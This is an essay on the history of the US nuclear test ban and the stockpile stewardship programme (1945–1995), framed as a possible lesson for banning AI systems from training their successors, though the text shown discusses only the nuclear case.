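# Stockpile stewardship as the price of the nuclear test ban, and what it suggests for bans on AI-driven successor training

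## What nuclear tests gave the weapons laboratories, and how earlier limits were accepted (1945–1992)

Stockpile stewardship is the programme through which the United States keeps its nuclear weapons safe and reliable without test explosions. Congress set it up in 1993, and the weapons laboratories, which had opposed a complete test ban for decades, came to accept one alongside it. Their change of position bears on what a ban on research must offer the people whose work it ends, a question that now also faces those who want to forbid AI systems from training their own successors. In the nuclear case, the answer developed over thirty years of partial limits, each of which left the laboratories some other way to test.

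### What a test was for

Three US Department of Energy laboratories design the country's nuclear warheads. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear part of every warhead, and Sandia, which has sites near both, designs the electronic controls (von Hippel, 2019, *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*).

A thermonuclear weapon has two stages, the primary and the secondary. In the primary, chemical explosives compress a plutonium core, called the pit, until a fission chain reaction starts. The energy from that reaction sets off the secondary. If the primary yields too little energy, the secondary will fail, and the American Physical Society considers a low primary yield the most likely nuclear fault in an ageing weapon. Most of a warhead's parts lie outside these two stages. The National Academies estimated that a typical modern weapon has about 6,000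 components, and noted that a complete test ban would restrict testing of only the primary and secondary. Engineers could still test everything else as often as they liked.

Between 1945 and 1992 the United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union. These figures come from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and are repeated by the Congressional Research Service in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016). *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (1987), by the Livermore officials Miller, Brown and Alonso, gave four purposes for the tests. Some tests kept existing weapons in working order. Others proved new warheads, either because the armed forces wanted a new missile or bomber to carry them or because designers had found a safer way to build them. (One safety standard is that an accident which sets off the chemical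 explosive at a single point should produce no significant nuclear yield.) A third group exposed missiles, sensors and communications equipment to a real nuclear explosion to see what would survive. The rest explored ideas, partly to learn what the Soviet Union might be building.

According to the American Physical Society, few underground tests were explicitly meant to check weapons already in the stockpile; most were for developing new designs or studying weapon effects. A ban would therefore mainly have ended the development of new weapons, although the public debate from the late 1970s on was mostly about maintaining existing ones.

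The laboratories' reply concerned people more than hardware. A warhead design typically went through fewer than ten nuclear tests in its whole life, far too few for statistics, so the laboratories relied on the judgement of designers who had seen their predictions confirmed or refuted in Nevada. Miller and colleagues called weapon design "largely an empirical science". They conceded that most faults in deployed weapons had been fixed without a nuclear test, but argued that this was possible only because the scientists who chose the fixes had years of testing experience. Younger designers learned the trade by having older ones review their computer results. On this view, every test helped maintain the whole stockpile, whatever its nominal purpose, because it trained designers.

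Their main evidence came from the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, when both superpowers stopped testing. Seven new designs entered the US stockpile in those years. When testing resumed, the laboratories found that four of the 24 designs then in service had problems that only further tests could resolve. In one case, Los Alamos had replaced a warhead's chemical explosive with a safer one after two fatal accidents. It had relied on calculation and non-nuclear experiments to show that the new version would work, and the designers were so confident that they did not test it as soon as testing resumed. When they did, it produced a fraction of the expected yield. Livermore also said that skilled staff had begun to leave after only three years, while the Soviet Union had used the pause to prepare the most complex series of tests either country had yet conducted.

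### The price of the 1963 treaty

Radioactive fallout made nuclear testing a public issue. The 1954 US test series showed how far the danger extended, and that year Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, proposed a "standstill agreement" on nuclear explosions. Civilian and military officials in Washington resisted. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*, they thought the need for more advanced weapons was so urgent that it far outweighed any immediate danger to health.

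President Kennedy pushed harder for a test ban after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963 and first sought a complete ban. That effort failed, as earlier talks had, because the negotiators could not agree on how to monitor underground explosions. They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed underground tests but banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could more easily detect the other's explosions.

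The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, worried that the treaty would produce "euphoria" and make the country less vigilant. They made their support conditional on four Safeguards, steps the United States would take on its own, within the treaty's terms, to offset the risks they saw in it. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009), a Congressional Research Service study of the Safeguards, reprints the original text and traces the later changes.

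| Safeguard | What the Joint Chiefs asked for in 1963 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | A comprehensive, aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests | 1990: an "effective and continuing" programme, within treaty limits |
| B | Modern laboratories and research programmes that would attract and keep scientists | No major change by 1990 |
| C | Facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly | 1976: a basic capability only; 1993: Congress barred spending on it |
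| D | Better monitoring of the treaty and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity | 1990: two Safeguards, one for detecting explosions and one for intelligence |

The Safeguards helped win Senate approval within weeks. The Senate's party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, asked Kennedy for a guarantee, and on 10 September 1963 he wrote to them with "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that included the Safeguards. The letter won over Dirksen, the Republican leader, and the Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. The Safeguards did not satisfy every military officer. General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command had opposed the treaty in a closed session of a Senate subcommittee, and, according to Time's *Defense*, no senior administration official knew beforehand that he would testify.

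Safeguard A mattered most to the laboratories because it gave them a substitute channel, meaning research that a ban expressly permits, and often funds, to replace some of what the banned activity provided. In 1963 nobody could be sure how well underground testing would replace atmospheric testing, which is one reason the Joint Chiefs also wanted Safeguard C, the readiness to resume atmospheric tests. Underground testing proved a very good substitute. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Defense Department's senior official for atomic energy, said that without the tests since 1963 the United States would have had systems at best "a fraction as effective" as the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles. Five years later President Ford relaxed Safeguard C because underground results had made atmospheric tests less important and the readiness to resume them was expensive to maintain.

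Underground testing, the first substitute channel, therefore succeeded almost completely as a way of winning consent to the treaty. But the treaty did almost nothing to slow the development of new weapons, which the laboratories continued below ground. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what one thinks the treaty was for. It dealt with fallout, which had alarmed the public, and its supporters could not have won the Joint Chiefs' backing for much more.

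### Thresholds, and the ban that Carter did not get

The next two treaties limited the size of explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, so that neither side could pass off a weapon test as a peaceful explosion. The two countries did not ratify either treaty until 1990, after the United States had insisted on renegotiating the verification arrangements. The Senate approved both treaties 98 to 0 and attached the revised Safeguards to its consent.

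Laboratories can still run any experiment somewhere under a limit on where they test, and all but the largest under a limit on size. A complete ban stops all of them unless its drafters write in an exception. When Jimmy Carter took office in 1977, he set out to negotiate a complete ban rather than press for ratification of the two threshold treaties. Nobody had seriously tried to revive the idea since the talks of 1963. The idea met strong opposition at the Pentagon in the Nixon years, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

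Carter's negotiators made progress on verification, the old obstacle to a test ban. After many years of refusal, the Soviet Union accepted in principle that unmanned seismic stations could stand on its territory, according to *Low Threshold Test Ban* (1987), an article in *International Security*. Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests*, an article on the administration's "cold feet", describes how the emphasis of the objections in Washington then shifted from whether the United States could verify Soviet compliance to whether it could rely on its own weapons, a question on which the laboratories had far more authority than any outsider.

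In March 1977, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Secretary of Defense that a complete test ban was not then in the country's best interests, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). The State Department's declassified *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*, in a file dated 2 May 1978, records a White House meeting at which General David Jones opposed a ban on behalf of the Joint Chiefs. He cited doubts about verification and the laboratory directors' opinion that they could not keep adequate confidence in the stockpile without tests.

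Everyone else at the meeting said they could support a treaty of fixed duration, with some reservations, and much of the discussion was about what would make such a treaty acceptable. The participants agreed that it needed a strong programme of safeguards. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, wanted the government to announce a plan to resume tests when the treaty expired, because this would make it easier to retain laboratory staff and persuade Congress. State Department officials feared that such an announcement would undo much of the treaty's value in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. On the question of which experiments to permit, the Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department held that explosions of three to five kilotons would be adequate for solving reliability problems. All agreed that explosions equivalent to a few pounds or tons of explosive would still be "useful for maintaining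 the laboratories". Keeping weapon scientists employed was thus already part of the test ban debate fifteen years before stockpile stewardship.

General Jones admitted that the directors had been commenting on a treaty without an end date, and the meeting agreed to ask them about one of limited duration. Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, recalled in Los Alamos Science's *Harold Agnew Speaks Out* that he and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, also spent almost two hours making their case to President Carter in person, thanks to Energy Secretary James Schlesinger. "There's no question in my mind that Roger and I turned Carter around," he said, citing as proof the number of enemies they had made on the other side.

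Agnew was judging his own influence, so his account should be discounted somewhat. The National Security Archive also points to the collapse of détente and unresolved doubts about verification, and Kincade adds the prospect that the Senate would refuse to ratify. But the White House record supports Agnew's main point, since the Joint Chiefs based half their case on what the directors had told them. Carter drew back when agreement seemed near.

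The Federation of American Scientists, which favours arms control, called the argument that reliability required testing "most misleading" in 1978, saying that the laboratories had done little reliability testing and needed little. It also welcomed the decline in weapon design that the directors feared, provided it happened in both countries.

In 1980, at the White House's request, the Departments of Energy and Defense drew up an Augmented Test Program to prepare the stockpile for a possible complete ban. It called for 50 per cent more nuclear tests in each of the first two years and a further 25 per cent increase after that, with the emphasis on understanding the physics well enough to do without tests later. Carter approved it in principle but never put it to Congress for explicit approval. Funding for testing rose under President Reagan, but at Livermore most of the extra money went to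 research on beam weapons powered by nuclear explosions, part of his Strategic Defense Initiative against missiles. By 1987 the laboratories had met only a fraction of the programme's goals. Miller and colleagues concluded that any successor would need the endorsement of Congress and steady funding. This seems right, since one president's promise had not secured the programme's funding.

### Two reports from one laboratory

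In February 1987 the Reagan administration restated its position on testing, which it based on the country's dependence on nuclear weapons for its security. Outside government, the physicists and analysts Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel (1987) proposed a compromise in *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible*. Their proposal would have allowed unlimited tests below one kiloton at a special site, and on average one test a year of up to 15 kilotons to check the stockpile's reliability. Miller, Brown and Nordyke, all of Livermore, replied that lowering the 150-kiloton ceiling at all would be undesirable, and that new test bans would distract from negotiated cuts in the arsenals.

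Members of Congress wanted a second opinion on the laboratories' central claim. On 30 March 1987 five congressmen and Senator Edward Kennedy asked Batzel in a letter to make one of his physicists, Ray Kidder, available for a study. They wanted to know whether past problems with warheads showed that nuclear explosions were necessary to find or correct faults, or whether inspection, non-nuclear testing and remanufacture (building fresh copies of existing warheads) would be enough. Batzel agreed, gave Kidder access to the records, and announced that George Miller, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, would write a separate report. Both reports appeared that October and reached opposite conclusions.

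Miller and colleagues answered yes to the first question. One-third of the designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of those cases a nuclear test had revealed the problem. Experts had believed each of these weapons was sound when it entered service. Miller and colleagues relied heavily on two cases. The warhead for the air-launched cruise missile gave a small fraction of its expected yield in a final test at low temperature, although non-nuclear experiments at the same temperature had shown nothing wrong. When Livermore rebuilt the warhead for the Poseidon missile with a more stable explosive, the yield was lower than predicted, and the designers still could not explain why.

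In *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons*, an abridgement of his classified study, Kidder (1987) examined the 14 designs that opponents of a test ban cited most often. According to his abstract, the problems with these designs had "little if any relevance" to keeping the 1987 stockpile reliable. He found good reason for high confidence in the existing weapons, and thought they were robust enough for the laboratories to trust remanufactured copies as well, without a nuclear test.

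The two sides largely agreed on what had happened but disagreed about whether it would happen again. Livermore's own evidence gives Kidder some support. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that several early failures resulted from the 1958–1961 moratorium and that the laboratories had long since dealt with them. The cruise-missile warhead that failed was a new design about to be deployed, and a country that had stopped introducing new designs would not face that kind of surprise. The rebuilt Poseidon warhead had a lower yield than expected, but the yield was still acceptable, and the test changed only the maintenance advice to the Navy. However, three of the eleven designs that had joined the arsenal since 1970 had needed additional tests, so not all the problems were old. The Poseidon result also casts doubt on the assumption that a copy will behave like the original.

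On the second question, the two sides disagreed less than their rhetoric suggested. Miller and colleagues gave "a qualified 'yes' over the short term and a definite 'no'" beyond it. They defined the short term as the time it takes for the judgement of test-experienced staff to fade, perhaps as little as three to five years. An advisory committee of the University of California, which managed both design laboratories, agreed with Miller and colleagues that tests had historically been needed. It considered recruitment and retention the most serious issue under a complete ban, and rejected critics' suspicion that the laboratories had deliberately designed weapons that would need testing. The disagreement therefore depended mainly on how quickly expertise would decay and whether anything could replace the experience of testing. Nobody could settle that in 1987, because the only trial to date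 had lasted three years and had taken place without preparation.

Miller and colleagues listed possible replacements for testing, including a very large laser for fusion research, better X-ray machines for photographing explosively driven metal, faster computers, and work on conventional munitions that drew on similar skills. They thought such measures could slow the erosion of expertise but "cannot stop it", and would not attract the best people without an important national mission. Livermore also judged that tests under 100 tons would add little or nothing to confidence in the weapons, and its studies so far suggested that a ceiling below 15 kilotons was too low for full certification. In 1978 the Energy Department had estimated that solving reliability problems required tests of three to five kilotons. The two figures do not strictly conflict, because repairing a fault is a different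 task from certifying a complete weapon. But a five-kiloton limit agreed under Carter would have been too low for full certification by Livermore's 1987 estimate.

Kidder, the laboratory's best-informed critic, recommended that Congress earmark money for a "Readiness Program", through which the Energy Department would prepare to maintain the stockpile without nuclear explosions. Miller and colleagues, who defended the laboratory, wanted something like a revived Augmented Test Program and a detailed study of how to reduce reliance on tests. The only point both sides agreed on was that preparation should be funded before a ban came into force.

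### The 1992 moratorium

Events outside the United States made the technical argument less important. Mikhail Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests from August 1985 through 1986, though Reagan did not halt American ones. After an underground test in Kazakhstan leaked radiation in February 1989, public anger led to the closure of the main Soviet test site, and only one more Soviet test followed, in the Arctic, on 24 October 1990. Gorbachev declared another moratorium a year later, and Boris Yeltsin extended it. France stopped testing in April 1992. The end of the Cold War also reduced the armed forces' need for improved warheads, whose development had always been the main reason for tests.

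Meanwhile, the debate in Congress had turned to safety. In July 1991 Kidder estimated how many tests it would take to add modern safety features to the weapons that lacked them (Federation of American Scientists, *Reports by Ray Kidder*). He revised the estimate that December in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder 1991), after President George H. W. Bush had announced reductions in the arsenal. His estimates treated testing as a finite job, with specific work to finish before it ended.

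The law Congress passed in 1992 took a similar approach. Its sponsors were Mark Hatfield, a liberal Republican who had seen Hiroshima as a young naval officer a month after the bombing; James Exon, a moderate Democrat on the Armed Services Committee; and George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader. They attached it to a spending bill for energy and water projects. The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment stopped all US tests for nine months, until 1 July 1993. It then permitted up to 15 more before 30 September 1996, and Britain, which had no test site of its own, could share in up to three of them. After that date, it forbade testing unless another country tested. It also required the President to report to Congress every year on a plan for a complete international ban by the same date.

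The 15 tests were a temporary and narrow substitute for the earlier test programme. Von Hippel describes the conditions as quite stringent. A safety test had to involve adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. For a reliability test, the President had to certify to Congress that it was vital to national security. Neither condition allowed tests of new designs or of weapon effects, which had made up most of the programme since 1945. Bush signed the bill on 2 October 1992, very reluctantly by von Hippel's account. The last US nuclear test had taken place in September.

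## How the laboratories came to accept a complete ban (1993–1996)

Bill Clinton became president in January 1993, when the moratorium had about five months left to run and the law still allowed up to 15 tests after it. He ordered the National Security Council to review the testing programme and determine how many more tests the country should carry out and whether the administration should support a complete ban. According to *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016), the larger question behind both was what role nuclear weapons, and the institutions that made them, would have after the Cold War. Victor Reis designed the programme that replaced testing, so he is an interested party.

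### The fifteen tests

In the spring of 1993 the laboratories asked the new secretary of energy, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15 tests: six for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. O'Leary had been a prosecutor and a utility executive and had no background in nuclear weapons. She astonished her staff by refusing to sign until she had learned more, and officials organised a meeting to brief her. Von Hippel attended it and has described what happened. He opposed testing, and a memo he had written against it had circulated among incoming officials.

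George Miller, lead author on Livermore's 1987 report, presented the tests for Livermore, and John Immele presented them for Los Alamos. Miller later listed their purposes for von Hippel. Some tests would show that submarine warheads worked with a chemical explosive less likely to go off in an accident and scatter plutonium. One test of each type of weapon in the stockpile would check that it worked. Others would give existing designs a wider margin between success and failure, make warheads easier to manufacture, fill gaps in basic physics, or study devices that a would-be nuclear power might build.

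Few of these fitted the conditions in the 1992 law. The safer explosive was the only new safety feature on offer, and the Navy had already refused it. The laboratories also did not appear to have specific doubts about any weapon's reliability. Von Hippel and Ray Kidder, the Livermore physicist who had contradicted Miller in 1987, told O'Leary they were sceptical.

Two other outsiders favoured testing for political reasons. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had advised the government on nuclear weapons for decades, thought the administration had to allow the tests if it wanted the laboratory directors' support when a treaty reached the Senate. James Schlesinger, Carter's energy secretary, wanted Britain to be able to test, and thought the United States might as well test too if Britain could. Crews in Nevada had already drilled a 1,600-foot hole for a British warhead.

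O'Leary remained unconvinced. As von Hippel remembered it 26 years later, Al Narath, the director of Sandia, then told her in effect that if the laboratories got as much money for not testing as they had for testing, "we could see it your way". Narath had less at stake than the directors of the two design laboratories, because a ban would leave Sandia free to test its electronics as before. But those directors had few alternatives. They could have appealed over O'Leary's head, but Clinton and the large Democratic majorities in Congress favoured a ban.

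Von Hippel heard that the secretaries of defence and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all opposed O'Leary when she took her conclusion to the National Security Council. Clinton sided with her. In a radio address on 3 July 1993, he extended the moratorium until at least September 1994. He acknowledged that more tests could help the country prepare for a ban and bring some improvements in safety and reliability. But he judged that testing would lead other countries to resume and would undercut American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that these harms outweighed the benefits. The Energy Department was to keep its ability to test, and the government would "explore other means" of maintaining confidence in the weapons.

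Clinton also said that if another country tested, he would direct the department to prepare its own tests and would ask Congress to approve them. China tested on 5 October 1993, the first of eight explosions before the treaty opened for signature. Von Hippel, who had joined the White House science office the month before, wrote a memo urging the administration not to carry out the threat. He argued that Russia and Britain would also resume testing if the United States did, which would wreck the effort to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it came up for renewal in 1995. The United States did not test in response.

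Clinton set out the new policy in one of two presidential directives affecting nuclear testing that he signed in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. Congress then put it into law in section 3138 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1994, which established the Stockpile Stewardship Program. The program's purpose, as the Congressional Research Service quotes the section, was to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. Weapon design comes first in the list that follows, ahead of manufacturing, reliability assessment and certification. Congress was promising to maintain a skill that would have little obvious use under a test ban. The provision addressed Livermore's old fear of losing experienced designers more than any known fault in the warheads.

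### Reis's plan

Reis moved from the Pentagon to the Energy Department in August 1993 to run its weapons programmes. Spivey (2020) recorded his recollections in *The architect of stockpile stewardship*, written for a Los Alamos magazine. Reis asked each of the three directors to send him a senior weapons designer and a senior scientist for a "truth-be-told" meeting away from the laboratories. Immele was one of the two from Los Alamos, and Miller joined the planning team from Livermore. Both men had argued for 15 tests that spring, but they were now helping to plan for a complete end to testing.

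Reis told the group that the country would probably not build any more new weapons or carry out any more tests. This removed the work that Los Alamos and Livermore were organised around, since they had always competed to design the next warhead. The team assumed that the stockpile would shrink from about 11,000 weapons to between 1,500 and 5,000 over 20 years, but keep much the same types. The laboratories would have to understand nuclear explosions well enough to find and fix any fault that arose as those weapons aged. In case this failed, the plan also had them advise the president on whether the country needed to test again, and carry out the tests if it did.

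The team recommended one major new project for each laboratory. Livermore would get the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments. Los Alamos would get DARHT, a machine for taking X-ray images of mock warheads as they implode. Sandia's project became a complex for microelectronics and engineering. Each project extended work already under way at its laboratory. Each laboratory would also have its own supercomputer, and scientists would continue to use the Nevada site for subcritical experiments, which shock plutonium with explosives but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

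There were technical reasons for all of this, but giving each laboratory one large project also helped keep the three united. According to von Hippel, each director specified the investments he considered essential to his support for a test ban. Florick (1996), in *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments*, notes that an official review of the laboratories, the Galvin Commission, had recommended keeping only one nuclear design laboratory and moving Livermore's stockpile work elsewhere. Some in the administration thought Livermore redundant after the Cold War, and von Hippel calls the laser a lifeline for it.

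Most of the equipment had been on the list of substitutes that Miller and colleagues thought inadequate in 1987. Reis offered the same kinds of tools on a much larger scale, and added the national mission that Miller's group had considered essential, which was maintaining the stockpile without tests. He thought the difficulty of the problem was part of its appeal, and that the laboratories "couldn't help themselves" because scientists love hard problems.

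The team estimated the cost at $4–5 billion a year for ten years, or $40–50 billion in all. This was about as much as the testing programme had required, so the country would save nothing by giving up tests. The White House promised slightly less. When von Hippel arrived there in September 1993, Bob Bell of the National Security Council was holding the budget office to a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons programme, with instructions to give the laboratories great freedom in spending it. Florick put the cost of the new tools at $70 billion over 20 years, or $3.5 billion a year. The three figures may not cover exactly the same work, but they are close enough to show the scale of spending everyone had in mind.

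The laboratories agreed to attempt the programme without being sure it would work, on condition that it was funded. Reis, its architect, recalled that they were sceptical at first but "willing to give it their best shot if resources were available". He said this long after the programme had come to look like a success, when he might have been expected to remember more enthusiasm. His account also matches Narath's remark to O'Leary and the directors' lists of essential investments.

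The money did not secure the moratorium, however, because O'Leary had turned down the 15 tests and Clinton had extended the halt before Reis took up his post. By the time he met the designers, they faced an end to testing whether or not they accepted a new mission. But the administration needed them to assure the Senate and the armed forces that the country could live with a permanent treaty, an assurance Carter had lacked in 1978.

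### How much yield a ban could allow

Negotiations on the treaty opened in Geneva in 1994. A ban on nuclear explosions has to define them, because laboratories can design experiments that release almost any amount of nuclear energy, from none to many kilotons. US officials mainly debated three limits, measured in TNT equivalent: 500 tons, four pounds, and zero.

Senior Pentagon officials wanted the highest yield limit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Seeks to Resume Underground Nuclear Tests* (1995), they planned tests of around 300 tons to check that ageing weapons would still work as designed, and asked for a margin of another 200 tons because designers cannot predict yields exactly. Their concern had grown since January 1995, when the administration decided that the treaty should be permanent. It had earlier expected to limit the treaty to ten years. Carter's officials had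 also considered both a time limit and an exemption for small tests. Once Clinton's administration gave up the time limit, its defence officials pressed harder for small tests.

The four-pound limit applied to "hydronuclear" tests, in which the nuclear reaction releases far less energy than the device's chemical explosive. The administration had originally sought to exempt these tests from the treaty. In June 1995 an Energy Department official told the Los Angeles Times that O'Leary firmly opposed anything above four pounds.

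Most arms control groups supported a zero-yield ban, and 24 senators, 22 of them Democrats, wrote to Clinton urging him to insist on a truly comprehensive treaty. In early July, India, on behalf of a group of non-aligned countries, and Indonesia proposed treaty texts that would prohibit low-yield tests. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists thought the Pentagon's proposal to allow small tests was absurd. "These are bombs," he said. An administration official said that the other four declared nuclear powers had adopted similar proposals, so an exemption for the United States would probably have extended to them too.

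The disagreement was partly about the purpose of a ban. *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate* (Péczeli and Goodwin, 2020) describes three views that had competed since the 1970s. Some people expected that countries unable to test would lose the ability to maintain their weapons and eventually disarm. Others mainly wanted to stop the spread and improvement of nuclear weapons. A third group thought a ban could end testing and still let countries keep a working deterrent. Allowing small tests would defeat the first purpose, but the third group could reasonably see them as a way to make the treaty last.

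Florick, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had advised the Pentagon on atomic energy, argued for allowing tests below one kiloton. Earlier tests had mostly ranged from tens of kilotons up to 150. He argued that the smaller explosions would let the nuclear powers check their existing weapons but would be too small for developing advanced new ones, so designs would stay frozen. He also pointed out that previous tests, however many, provided little information about weapons older than any the country had yet kept in service.

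According to Florick, the Defense and State Departments favoured low-yield tests in the final round of the debate, while Energy Department headquarters and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency favoured zero. The Los Angeles Times had reported in June that State and Energy were both resisting the Pentagon, so State may have changed its position over the summer. Florick adds that the laboratories also preferred low-yield tests and that Energy Department headquarters overruled them. This is a single account, and Florick shared the laboratories' preference. If he is right, the laboratories still wanted some nuclear testing two years after Reis had offered them a funded alternative.

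### The JASON review

JASON, a group of university and federal laboratory scientists that has long advised the government on defence, then took up the technical question. In 1994 it had said that hydronuclear tests were probably unnecessary. Its second study, *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), examined every type of weapon that the country planned to keep. Sidney Drell, who had told O'Leary that the 15 tests were politically necessary, chaired the panel, which included weapon designers. The panel delivered its conclusions on 3 August 1995.

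The argument depends on a process called boosting. A modern primary contains a small amount of hydrogen gas inside the pit. As the plutonium starts to fission, it heats the gas until the hydrogen nuclei fuse, releasing neutrons that greatly speed up the fission. If boosting fails, the primary may yield too little energy to set off the secondary. A test is therefore informative about a weapon's performance mainly if it is large enough for boosting to begin.

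Drell and colleagues found that four-pound tests were far too small for this. Designers would have to alter the device so much that a test would reveal little about small changes in the real weapon. At best, it could confirm that an accidental detonation at one point would produce no nuclear yield, and the arsenal did not need that confirmation. Tests of up to 100 tons would give some information about the fission before boosting, but the panel considered this a partial and possibly misleading guide to performance.

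At around 500 tons the gas ignites and begins to burn, and designers can extrapolate from the result to the full yield of an identical primary. The panel accepted that this had real value. If the laboratories had to remake a primary because its parts had aged, a 500-ton test would increase confidence that the new version worked. But parts would keep ageing, and the country would keep remaking them, for as long as it had the weapons. A few years of tests would improve the theory and the computer programs but would provide no direct evidence about a primary built 20 years later. The tests would have to continue indefinitely to be useful, and the ban would become just another threshold treaty.

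This was a serious objection to the Pentagon's proposal to test at 500 tons for about a decade. Even permanent low-yield testing would not cover the worst case, a fault so grave that the country lost confidence in a weapon. The panel thought that certifying the repair might require a test of the primary at full yield with ignition of the secondary, which meant more than ten kilotons, far above any limit under discussion. In such an emergency, the United States would have to use the clause, standard in its treaties, that allows a party to withdraw when its "supreme national interest" is at stake.

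The panel put two other measures ahead of 500-ton tests. The first was stockpile stewardship, which it said the country would need whether or not the treaty allowed small explosions. The second was to widen the weapons' performance margins, the difference between the lowest yield a primary might produce and the lowest yield that would set off the secondary. Engineers could do this simply, for example by adding more boost gas or replacing it more often. The panel also wanted the treaty to permit subcritical experiments, because they would show how weapon materials behave.

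Drell and colleagues largely agreed with Kidder's 1987 account of the faults that had needed nuclear tests in the past. Most had resulted from incomplete design work, and the laboratories had corrected them. In 1987, Livermore's officials had seen just as little value in tests under 100 tons, and had used this to argue against lowering the threshold. Eight years later the same judgement supported a limit of zero, since an exemption that gave the laboratories so little was hardly worth the diplomatic trouble.

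The review had limits. The panel assumed that the country would not develop new warhead designs. Its confidence also came from more than 1,000 past explosions, about 150 of them tests of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years, and a ban would end additions to that record. The panel warned that small changes in remade parts could accumulate over the decades and reduce confidence, that engineers would need self-discipline to avoid harmful "improvements", and that managers would have to motivate people in a field that had lost some of its glamour. It still concluded that the United States could accept a complete ban with no end date, provided that the country was ready to withdraw if necessary.

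### The announcement of 11 August 1995

Clinton rejected both the 500-ton and the four-pound options on the night of 10 August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Seek Lasting End to All Nuclear Tests* (1995). His *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* (1995) called for a "true zero yield" treaty. The United States interprets zero yield as banning any test that releases energy from a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, so subcritical experiments remain legal.

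The JASON review made it easier for Clinton to overrule the Pentagon, and Cornwell (1995), in *US backs end to nuclear testing*, thought it had settled the matter. But Clinton also had a diplomatic reason, since he expected zero yield to speed up talks in which every nuclear power would otherwise have argued for the exemption that suited it. The Acronym Institute's *Unfinished Business* ranks the zero-yield scope among the outcomes that went beyond what people had thought feasible in 1994. Clinton admitted that existing monitoring systems could not detect very small tests with high confidence, so zero yield was not easy to verify.

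In a written statement the same day, Clinton said that the secretary of energy and the laboratory directors had assured him that they could maintain the deterrent through stockpile stewardship without nuclear testing. He set out six Safeguards as the conditions on which the United States could enter the treaty. The International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*, a State Department fact sheet, gives their full text. The table labels the Safeguards with the letters used in the version Clinton sent to the Senate in 1997, which the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* reprints.

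| Safeguard | Clinton's commitment |
|---|---|
| A | Stockpile stewardship, including a broad range of continuing experiments |
| B | Modern laboratories and research programmes that attract and keep scientists |
| C | A basic capability to resume the banned tests if the treaty ceases to bind the United States |
| D | Research to improve monitoring of the treaty |
| E | Intelligence on nuclear arsenals and weapons programmes worldwide |
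| F | Readiness to withdraw if the government can no longer certify a critical weapon type |

Safeguards A and B set out what the laboratories would receive under the bargain. In 1963 Safeguard A had given them underground tests to replace atmospheric ones, and in 1995 it gave them stewardship to replace underground tests. Safeguard B promised to keep scientists at work on programmes "on which continued progress in nuclear technology depends". The Joint Chiefs had written that phrase when everyone expected new warheads to follow, and Clinton's officials kept it even though they hoped the new treaty would end the development of advanced warheads.

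Safeguard F, which had no counterpart in 1963, set out how the United States would leave the treaty. The secretaries of defence and energy would first have to tell the president that they could no longer certify a high level of confidence in the safety or reliability of a weapon type they considered critical to the deterrent. The laboratory directors, the commander of the strategic forces and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments, would advise them. The president, in consultation with Congress, "would be prepared" to withdraw and carry out whatever tests the problem required. This wording did not oblige him to withdraw, but it gave other governments advance notice that the United States would treat the failure of a single important weapon type as grounds for leaving.

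These promises came from one president, and Senator Joseph Biden later observed, in a debate that the Congressional Research Service quotes, that Clinton could not bind his successors with a statement of policy. Clinton knew that the programme would need money long after he left office, and called for bipartisan support over "the next decade and beyond". Carter's Augmented Test Program had faded within a few years for lack of such support.

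### The question from General Shalikashvili

The announcement also created an annual reporting and certification requirement, known as the annual assessment, in which the laboratory directors say whether the weapons are sound and whether a test is needed. Reis traces it to his efforts to win over the Pentagon, where his plan had met with disbelief: "We always test our airplanes before we fly them!" He suggested that General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, look the directors in the eye and ask whether they thought they could maintain the stockpile without testing. Shalikashvili did so, and then said that someone should ask them again every year, as the weapons aged and the laboratories learned more.

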